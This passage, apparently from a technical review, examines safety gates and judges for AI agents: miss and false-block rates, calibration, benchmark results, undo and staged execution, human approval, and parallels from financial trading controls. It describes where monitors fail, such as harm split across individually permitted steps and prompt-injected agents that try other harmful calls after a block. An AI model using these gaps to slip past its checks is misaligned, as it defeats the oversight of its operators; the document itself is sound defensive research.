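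A system that could hold the payment and release it on confirmation would solve the problem, but only where a delay does no harm. A company can also change the policy to an enforceable one, such as "no payment before confirmation" or "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second policy still risks one unconfirmed payment at a time.

The theorem also assumes that the gate's facts are correct, including the date and the recipient's identity. It further assumes that blocking is a safe fallback, because Ray treats a blocked action as having no effect.

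### Checking the rules for mistakes

Before using a set of rules, engineers want to know whether it contains mistakes, such as a rule that can never apply. Ray proves that in some rule languages, no program can determine even whether a set of rules will ever block anything.

If a filter's rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero, no tool can always tell whether the rules will ever block an action. Such rules can imitate any computer program, one step per action, by storing the program's memory as two numbers. An engineer could then write rules that block an action only if the imitated program finishes. A tool that could always tell whether rules ever block anything could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

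The gate can still apply these rules, because it only has to deal with one action at a time. Engineers can also keep the rules checkable by writing them in a more limited language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. If a rule compares a total with $1,000, the exact value above $1,000 doesn't matter, so in whole dollars the tool has to consider only 1,002 cases, from 0 to 1,000 and "more". If every recipient has a separate total, checking one recipient covers them all. Daily caps work too, because each day starts a new counter instead of lowering the old one. This language can express spending caps, rate limits, "log in before opening a record" and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

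### Misses and false blocks

A counter cannot check some rules, such as a ban on emailing private data. For these rules, a judge scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks.

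The information available about an action limits how good the trade-off between the two can be. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that no threshold or combination of scores can beat that limit using the same information. Further improvement requires giving the judge more information.

Whether an action is authorised can depend on its context. Ray constructed 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same instruction, which came from the user in one case and from an untrusted tool's output in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. Given the context, Qwen2.5-7B gave the unauthorised case the higher score 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for the 3B version was 56.1%, and the 0.5B version gave both cases the same score every time. The judge also needs to see the policy because, as *AdaGuard* (2026) points out, one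 company may allow an operation, such as sending a document, that another restricts.

As with the risks certified from logs, small error rates add up over a long task. If a judge misses 5% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten harmful attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.5%. False blocks add up the same way, so a 5% false-block rate would interrupt 54% of harmless 15-call tasks.

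A judge's errors are rarely independent. If it misses one action, it will probably miss an identical one, and it will block all ten copies of an action it recognises. The calculation is therefore a rough guide for varied attempts and can be badly wrong for repeated ones.

### Conformal calibration

UNISafe used conformal calibration to limit false alarms. Engineers can use the same method to limit a judge's miss rate if they have examples of known harmful actions. Suppose they have 99 examples and want a miss rate of at most 5%. They score all the examples with the judge and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new harmful action resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among them. The action gets through only if its score falls into one of the lowest five positions, which happens at most 5% of the time.

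With n examples of harm and a target τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down. If k is zero, the gate has to block everything, so a 5% target needs at least 19 examples. If the 5% has to cover a task with ten calls, the simplest method allows 0.5% per call, which needs at least 199 examples. If engineers calibrate on whole tasks instead, they don't have to divide the target among calls, but they need examples of whole tasks.

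The method works with any judge, although a poor one will block many harmless actions. The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Most importantly, new harmful actions have to resemble the examples, because a new kind of harm can score lower than all of them. An attacker can also mislead a judge with manipulated text, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary cases carries no guarantee against attacks.

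Ray tried the method on 23 judges. Those named range from small open-weight models of 2024, such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, to Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025. The judges scored 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 malicious goals from AgentDojo, seeing only the text of each instruction. To meet a 5% target, every judge had to block everything.

The size of the dataset explains this result. Ray used half of the 35 malicious goals for calibration and the other half for testing, which left 17 or 18 examples when the method needs 19, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. At a 10% target, the threshold is the lowest score among those examples, so a single outlier can set it too low. At that target, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters missed 1.0% of the malicious goals but blocked 78.0% of the ordinary tasks. The judges were also far from perfect. The chance that a judge scored a random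 malicious goal above a random ordinary task ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not consistently better.

Results were much better on an easier set of 60 labelled tool calls. At the same 10% target, Qwen2.5-7B missed 6.4% of the violations and blocked 3% of the harmless calls.

### Newer judges

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on policies such as spending limits, permitted hours and access only to one's own records. Every violation used a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would have caught none of them. The main test had 1,070 episodes, half of them with a violation, and a smaller test had 304 episodes from unfamiliar groups of scenarios.

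The researchers trained one of the judges, Qwen3-14B, over ten rounds. In each round, a language model wrote new requests meant to provoke violations, and the researchers trained the judge on the resulting calls. PolicyGuard-4B is a small judge that other researchers had trained to detect policy violations. For comparison, the researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent with the policy in its instructions and no separate judge.

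| Judge | Misses, main test | False blocks, main test | Misses, unfamiliar scenarios | False blocks, unfamiliar scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
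| None (Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy) | 14.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.2% |

The trained judge had the fewest misses, but at its main-test miss rate, at least one of ten independent violation attempts would still get through 58% of the time. It flagged violations more reliably than it blocked them. In the main test, it flagged 96.8% of violating calls for at least a closer look, along with 5.3% of compliant ones. These flags would help if a person were available to check them.

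These judges were also doing work that ordinary code could have done. To verify the labels, Shang and colleagues wrote a program that checked each call against the policy, using both the call and what happened when it ran. Simple code can compare an amount with a $500 limit. The researchers correctly point out that companies often have only a written policy and no code to match it. But where someone can write the check and the data is available before the call, a rule avoids these errors. The test policies came from templates that were also used in training, so performance on a new kind of policy could be worse.

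In an outside test on 114 recorded runs by teams of agents, the trained judge let a violation through in 18.8% of the runs that contained one and blocked at least one call in two thirds of the compliant runs. The second figure is uncertain because only 18 runs were compliant, but it is plausible because even a low error rate per call adds up over a long task. With about 15 calls per run, a false-block rate of 7% per call would be enough to produce it.

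### Blocking changes what the agent does next

All these tests score a fixed set of actions. In real use, an agent will do something else after the gate blocks its call, and the gate has to handle that action too.

Ray measured this by running an agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate, 949 times each. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judges were the 3B and 7B versions of the same 2024 model, each with its own threshold.

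| | No gate | 3B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The 3B judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it still blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge reduced task success only slightly, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance. The figures would probably be quite different with current models, since both the agent and the judges were small and more than two years old.

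Ray then repeated 389 of the runs and compared them in pairs. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking a call can steer the agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of these cases may be noise, because the agent's behaviour varied between runs even without a gate. The same 389 tasks then produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second.

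The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these counts. Two agents can behave identically until something blocks them, after which one gives up and the other tries a different harmful call. Records made without a gate look the same for both, as do a judge's scores on those records, so no analysis of such data can show how many blocks each agent will need. Offline scores were also a poor guide in practice. Gemma 2, Ray's reference judge in the offline comparison, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried in live runs.

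If engineers know how the agent reacts to being blocked, they can calculate the gate's best strategy. In Ray's two-step example, a blocked agent tries again. To keep the risk of harm at 5%, a gate that keeps a record of the first attempt blocks 0.55 harmless calls per task on average. A gate that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14. But this calculation requires a model of the agent's reactions, which is another model of consequences that engineers may not have.

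An agent's behavior also depends on whether the gate explains its refusals. When Sankar and colleagues' gate gave no reasons, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. When the gate gave reasons, the model made 144 blocked calls while attempting 104. Across all five models, the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1% when the gate gave reasons, but most refusals still ended the attempt.

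### Harm assembled from permitted steps

A gate that judges each action separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each passes the $100 check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Financial regulators have rules against splitting transactions for this reason.

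Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate individual checks cannot solve this problem, because no single step contains the evidence. That is correct for checks without memory, but a gate that keeps a daily total, like the one for Ray's transfer cap, would stop the third purchase. The company in this example had a policy but never turned it into a rule. The total also has to include all related purchases, so the gate would fail if the agent spread them over several accounts that nobody had linked.

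A rule can also fail if the software checks it too early. Suppose an insurer wants a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The software finds a total of $210,000 and approves an automatic quote. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but the software doesn't check again. The insurer can fix this by repeating the check immediately before it commits to the quote.

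The hardest of Kurady and colleagues' examples involves judgement. An insurer requires a senior review if an application has three or more irregularities. The software finds four. Three later steps each dismiss one for a defensible reason, so the final count is one and no review happens. A gate could recount from the original documents if the earlier steps had not deleted them, but someone would have to decide again whether each irregularity mattered. If a language model did this, it might make the same questionable decisions as the software it was checking. Kurady and colleagues propose a design for such recounts but have not measured how well it works.

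A gate can also lack information that does not exist yet. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care robot that a caregiver asks to visit three rooms. The plan can pass a check against the instructions and policies before anyone knows that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and nobody can tell whether the robot moves safely until it is moving. They conclude that safe operation needs separate checks at all three stages. This is convincing for a robot, but a gate on a software agent can combine the first two checks because it can read the company's database just before each call. It still does not observe what the call does afterwards.

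Someone also has to think of a dangerous combination before writing a rule against it. The customer-service agents that Sankar and colleagues tested had 43 tools between them, which allows 79,507 different sequences of three calls, not counting differences in files, amounts and recipients. Predicting accumulated risk, as DreamGuard does, can catch combinations that nobody listed, but it brings back the errors of a learned model. Forbidding the individual steps is safer, but many of them are part of ordinary work, as the read-only test showed.

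## Undo, small steps, safe stopping and human approval

A filter that lets ordinary steps through will also let some harmful ones through. Engineers can limit the damage by making actions reversible, changing the plant a little at a time, or leaving doubtful cases to a person. These methods still require some knowledge of consequences, but often much less than a full model contains.

### Undo

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for undo in software agents. They argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so their software lets the agent act first and the user reverse the action afterwards. It could, for example, copy an email before deleting it. Where an action can't be undone, permissions limit the damage. An agent might be allowed to read email but not send it.

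Whether undo works depends on the action's effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions with a scheme that has its roots in database research:

| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Renaming a private file |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a hotel room that the user can cancel for a fee |
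| Final | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Emailing a trade secret to a competitor |

Few actions are reversible in this strict sense. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but Waghmare and Sufi would count sending that message as irreversible if it was meant for outsiders, who may already have read it.

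Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools for AI agents on a five-level scale. They put 333 in the lowest class, for actions that only read data. Of the other 203, they judged that 31 could be undone exactly and put 115 in the highest class, for effects that can't be undone. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance, and some tools may have safer uses than their rating suggests.

Undo can also cause damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then added to it. Restoring the copy saved before the edit removed both changes. A merge procedure kept the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

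Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in an online shop that receives one order a minute. If the owner notices after ten minutes and takes another minute to correct it, about eleven customers will have ordered at the wrong price. Undo therefore gives little protection against delayed effects.

Restoring the agent is not enough either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing steps from an agent's conversation does not reverse a file change or a request to an outside server. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this can lead to a double payment. An agent transfers money, something fails, and the software restores the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent then tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the second transfer as a separate payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)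 concludes that a retry is safe only with evidence that the first attempt did not run, that repeating it has no further effect, or that the recipient will discard duplicates.

### Staged execution

It is safer to hold an action back than to reverse it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that treats a whole task as one transaction, as a database does:

1. The agent changes a temporary copy of its files, and its later steps read from that copy.
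2. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. The system records which results each change or message depends on.
4. Before anything takes effect, the system checks the whole set of changes and messages against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
5. If the set passes, the system updates the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards everything.

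Running commands on a copy of local files largely removes the need to predict their effects. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it was allowed to work. On the copy, the command deleted more files than the policy permitted, so the system discarded the deletions. The system also uses its record of dependencies to catch harm spread over several steps, such as when an agent summarizes a log file that contains a password and the summary later ends up in a message.

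Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a policy violation. An unprotected agent committed all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, including tool permissions and output filters, stopped 14 before they took effect and detected five more afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. In five further cases where an agent had made a mistake, rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of harm Cordon is designed to address, so the perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle violations that its policy doesn't cover.

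Cordon cannot recall a message once it has left the outbox. It also can't hold some outside actions there, because the agent needs the reply to continue. One example is a query to an unknown server, which could react harmfully.

### Learning what cannot be undone

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a neural network to estimate reversibility from recordings, without anyone labelling the actions. The network receives two moments from a recording in random order and predicts which came first. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table and breaks is always on the table before it is on the floor. A ball bounces back, so each position comes first about half the time. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the method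 treats the change as irreversible.

A learning program can use this estimate as a penalty or as a filter. The filter rejects actions that look irreversible and makes the controller choose again. In a simulated task, a cart had to balance a pole for up to 50,000 steps. With the filter and a well-chosen threshold, even a controller that chose actions at random never dropped the pole. Standard learning programs typically lasted fewer than 3,000 steps.

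The penalty was better suited to Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck against walls. Only about 1% of moves are irreversible, but roughly half of the levels cannot be solved without one, so a filter that blocked every irreversible move would make those levels impossible. With the penalty, the program got stuck less often and still solved nearly every level.

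*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only moments that are close together, which hides slow reversals, and for using one threshold everywhere. The order of events in the recordings also shows what usually happened, which may differ from what is possible now. If an operator always restored deleted files from a backup, deletion will look reversible even after the backup has failed.

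### Penalties for lost options

Other researchers measure how many options an action removes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state s after an action with the state b that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max{ R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 },

where the sum runs over all N possible states y, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. The program subtracts a multiple of d from the agent's reward, so the agent can still break eggs for an omelette but will walk around a vase.

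Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four states. For simplicity, let R be 1 for every reachable state. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the total penalty is 0.75. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases. But the newer penalty levels off quickly. With many vases, breaking k of them gives a total penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so once an agent has broken ten, breaking another ninety adds almost nothing to the penalty.

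The choice of baseline can create perverse incentives. If the agent has to preserve the starting state, it may take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and following both cases forward to include delayed effects.

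Attainable utility preservation is a related penalty that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. It penalises gains as well as losses. Both penalties compare actions with a "do nothing" action, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Doing nothing is a poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. If a car is rolling toward a wall, the baseline is a crash. Attainable utility preservation would penalise braking because it preserves abilities that the crash would destroy. Relative reachability would not penalise braking, but it would also not penalise any swerve that left at least as many options as the crash.

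### Does judging reversibility need a model of consequences?

Krakovna and colleagues' formula assumes that someone knows which states the agent can reach. Ferret likewise writes that judging reversibility requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics. If so, a filter without a trustworthy model of consequences cannot reliably tell which actions are reversible.

However, the model the filter needs can be much smaller. Before the agent deletes a file, the filter needs to know whether a complete copy exists, whether the agent can write it back and whether anyone will act on the deletion before then. It doesn't have to predict how the loss would affect the company. *POLAR* (2026) stores this kind of knowledge as links between tools. A tool with an exact inverse gets a score w. If another tool can only compensate for its effect, with a loss rated ℓ, the score is w(1 − ℓ). Tools that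 use something up or have outside effects get zero.

Engineers can also test a reversal directly by saving the state, running the action, reversing it and comparing the result with the original. Waghmare and Sufi did this with Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and found that the documented way to undo a commit did not fully restore the state if a merge was in progress. They did not need to predict the commit's consequences. But such a test covers only the parts of the state that the engineers compare.

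Even the small model is hard to get right. When Sufi reviewed the tool ratings, 75 of 148 matched the original draft and 67 were more severe. Sufi had mostly approved ratings proposed by an AI system, so the match rate does not measure accuracy. Some disagreements were about who might see a change and who could reverse it, facts that a filter also lacks on the open internet.

The filter's assumptions about unfamiliar tools therefore matter a great deal. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unrecognised call as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a way to compensate for them, which is more dangerous.

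The small model works well for files and databases that the filter controls, but it does not measure harm. For example, operators can reverse a blackout by restoring power, but a patient on a ventilator may die before they do.

### Small steps

Sometimes nobody can predict the effect of a large change, but small changes have small effects. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting of a machine or treatment and tries only settings whose safety can be inferred from nearby ones.

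Let f(x) be the measured result of setting x, which must never fall below h. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a limit L on how steeply f can change. A Gaussian process, the statistical method from the discussion of model errors, gives a lower bound ℓ(x) on the result. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x that already counts as safe satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

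where d is the distance between the two settings. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the safe range, SafeOpt tries the one it is least sure about.

Suppose grid operators want to know how high they can set the voltage while at least 90% of a region's generation stays connected. They assume that each extra kilovolt disconnects at most two percentage points. At 420 kV, the lower bound on the connected share is 98%. That share can fall by eight points before it reaches the limit, so settings up to 424 kV count as safe. They try 424 kV and get a lower bound of 96%, which extends the safe range by 3 kV to 427 kV.

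Suppose relays at several plants trip at 425 kV and disconnect 15% of the generation. SafeOpt may try 426 kV and cause the outage, because the earlier results fitted the assumed slope and showed no sign of the drop. Smaller steps would not have reduced the damage, since any step past 425 kV trips the same relays. If the drop were spread over 0.1 kV, the correct L would be 150 points per kilovolt, and the first step could be only about 0.05 kV. If the drop is instantaneous, no finite L is large enough.

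Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting if its assumptions hold. That proof does not cover the rule-of-thumb error bands mentioned earlier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with such a band and a correct L, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. They point out that users cannot safely estimate L by experiment, because every experiment must itself be safe.

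SafeOpt also assumes that trying a setting does not change the plant for the next trial. This is reasonable when tuning a robot's controller. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once for that use. The assumption is less reasonable for a treatment whose effects build up, although clinical trials similarly raise doses in small steps.

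### When to ask a person

A filter can also hand a decision to someone who knows more. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. The language model scores several possible actions, and conformal calibration sets a threshold so that the actions above it include the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if only one action passes the threshold and asks for help if several do. Suppose someone tells a robot to put away "the cup" when there are two. With scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2, both choices pass, so the robot asks which cup the person meant.

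This helps with unclear instructions, but a robot that is confidently wrong won't ask. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead has the robot call for help when a learned estimate of reversibility suggests it has reached a state it can't leave. If an action can't be undone, the robot has to ask before taking it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

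### How well people catch harmful requests

Recent measurements show that human approval can be a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, where each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated judge stopped 89% of the same commands.

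Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they missed most of them even when fresh. They may have been less careful because they knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to make the automated judge the default.

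Adding the testers to the judge would have helped very little. The judge missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the judge alone.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found better results with ordinary users. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

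Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. The group with rules saw 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for the group asked about every action, but it blocked less of the overreach. By Yan's counts, it blocked about 40%, and the reported gap of 20.1 percentage points implies about 60% for the other group. People with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

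The catch rates of 13.6% and about 60% come from very different tasks. Yan's participants saw a few everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers saw long series of commands. Reviewers also can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not explain the effect, for example when a routine-looking command ran a script with unknown contents.

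A clear description of one action may not be enough for a person to judge it, because the evidence of danger can lie in earlier steps, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. With staged execution, developers could show people all the changes before they take effect. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands. But they may reject a plan because they dislike it, so this figure does not measure how well they notice danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that approval requests also state whether the action is reversible.

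The error rate of a filter that depends on human approval should include the reviewers' errors. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs through a rule that requires human approval for risky calls. It would have flagged the harmful action for review in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify one. If reviewers caught 13.6% of those actions, they would stop about four. The rule would also have generated 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, and more requests would probably make reviewers less attentive.

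### When stopping is unsafe

Asking a human for approval also takes time, and the plant has to stay safe until the answer arrives. In the earlier grid example, a 6% deficit lowers the frequency from 49.9 to 49.5 Hz in just over a second, so no human operator could decide in time.

Many filters, including the one by Baheri and Wei, rely on being able to stop the agent safely. But stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the plant:

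- A car keeps moving when its controller switches off, and even a controlled stop can be dangerous on a railway crossing.
- If a program halts after taking money from one account and before adding it to another, the money is missing from both.
- An open trading position can keep losing money while nobody manages it.
- A patient who suddenly stops taking an epilepsy drug may have seizures.

Baheri and Wei's recursion can include this danger. Let σ(s) be the highest plausible probability of harm if the agent halts in state s. They set it to zero. If it can be higher and the shield permits HALT, the certified risk becomes

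Vₖ(s) = max{ σ(s), the highest plausible risk of any other permitted call },

with V₀(s) = σ(s), because the agent also stops when it runs out of calls. The certified risk can then never be lower than the risk of halting. Forbidding everything except HALT no longer guarantees a safe shield, so there may be no shield that meets the limit.

In the bank transfer, σ is 0 before the first step, 1 between the two steps and 0 after the second. The shield must therefore forbid HALT between the steps, and it may permit the first step only after confirming that the agent will certainly be able to complete the second or reverse the first.

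The same reasoning applies to any plant without a neutral action. As in the classical filters, the fallback must be able to take over safely from every state that might follow an approved action. But it cannot keep acting once the fuel or money runs out, so it has to meet two further conditions:

1. **It reaches a resting state in time.** In that state, the plant stays safe without further action until someone takes over. An aircraft can circle while it waits, but it has to land before it runs out of fuel.
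2. **It keeps what it needs.** The controller must not be able to use up the fallback's fuel, money or access rights, and the filter must not block the fallback's own actions.

Engineers can sometimes create a neutral action, as databases do with transactions. If a program stops halfway through a transfer between two accounts, the database discards the unfinished changes and both accounts return to their earlier balances. Cordon does something similar for an agent's files. But if the software crashes while a command is running, Cordon may be unable to determine how much of the command took effect, in which case it leaves the matter for a person to review.

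If no fallback meets all the conditions, the filter can only choose the option with the lowest estimated risk. It must then compare continuing with stopping, which for a patient or a trading position requires a model of what happens when nobody acts.

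## Limits and trading halts in financial markets

Stock markets have run automated filters for decades, even though nobody can reliably predict how prices will respond to a trade. Brokers check each order before sending it to an exchange, and the exchange checks it again. If prices still fall too far, trading stops.

### The path of an order

In the United States, brokers must check orders under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires them to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an inappropriate price or size, and apparent duplicates. The EU regulation RTS 6 has similar requirements. Its article on *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, which British law has kept, also limits how many messages a firm may send.

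For an order to buy q shares at price p, the main checks are

p·q ≤ M, |p − r| ≤ c·r, and E + p·q ≤ L.

M is the largest permitted order value, r is a reference price, such as the last trade price, and c is the width of the "price collar" around it. E is the firm's current exposure, and L is its capital limit. The final check keeps a running total, like a spending cap for a software agent.

A filter that limits a firm's holdings has to count buy orders that are still waiting for a seller. Suppose the limit is $10 million, the firm holds $8 million of shares, and a program sends three buy orders of $1.5 million at once. If the filter counts only completed trades, all three orders pass and the firm ends up with $12.5 million of shares.

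The rules in *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the British markets regulator, the FCA, require exchanges to run their own price collars and size limits. American exchanges also use price bands for individual shares, described in *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020). The bands lie 5%, 10% or more above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the best available price stays beyond a band for 15 seconds, trading in the share halts for five minutes.

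The last layer stops the whole market. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading halts for 15 minutes. A 13% fall causes another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. American exchanges introduced such halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they stopped the market on only one day before 2020, and then four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

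### Which limits contain a forecast

Limits on order size, message rates and duplicates require no price forecast. A price collar requires two modest assumptions, that the last price was roughly right and that a sudden large move away from it is probably a mistake.

A capital limit caps how much a firm holds, not how much it can lose. Shares bought with the firm's own money can lose at most what they cost. But a firm can also take a short position by selling borrowed shares to buy back later, and its potential loss is then unlimited because the price can keep rising. Turning a limit on exposure into a limit on losses requires assuming a largest possible price move.

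Value at risk puts such an assumption inside the filter. A portfolio's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is

VaR = the smallest x for which P(loss > x) ≤ 1%.

The probability P comes from a model, which engineers usually fit to recent prices. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, VaR is about 2.33·σ times the size of the position. With σ = 2%, a VaR limit of $4.66 million permits a position of $100 million. If the measured σ falls to 1% after some quiet months, the same limit permits $200 million, so the filter allows the largest positions just before a calm period ends.

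VaR also doesn't measure the size of losses beyond x. A bet with a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion, and no other possible loss, has a VaR of zero.

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, shows how a value-at-risk (VaR) limit can fail. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit and then adopted a new model, which cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then enlarged their positions, and the bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank's own review found that a spreadsheet had divided by a sum instead of an average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. A limit on position size would not have depended on the model, although managers could still have raised or ignored it.

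### Knight Capital, August 2012

Trading limits that don't depend on a forecast still work only if software enforces them. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of American share trading, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when the customer's order was complete. Before the incident, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that, on the eighth server, still switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Programmers had later moved the counter that stopped this function, and nobody had tested the function since.

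The router produced over 4 million trades in 397 million shares from 212 customer orders. That is about 100 shares per trade, so a limit on the size of each order would not have caught the problem. The SEC points to the lack of a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a comparison that needs only arithmetic.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions piled up, but no software enforced it. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, together more than 3,000 times the limit, and eventually lost over $460 million. Its monitoring tool showed positions but not limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

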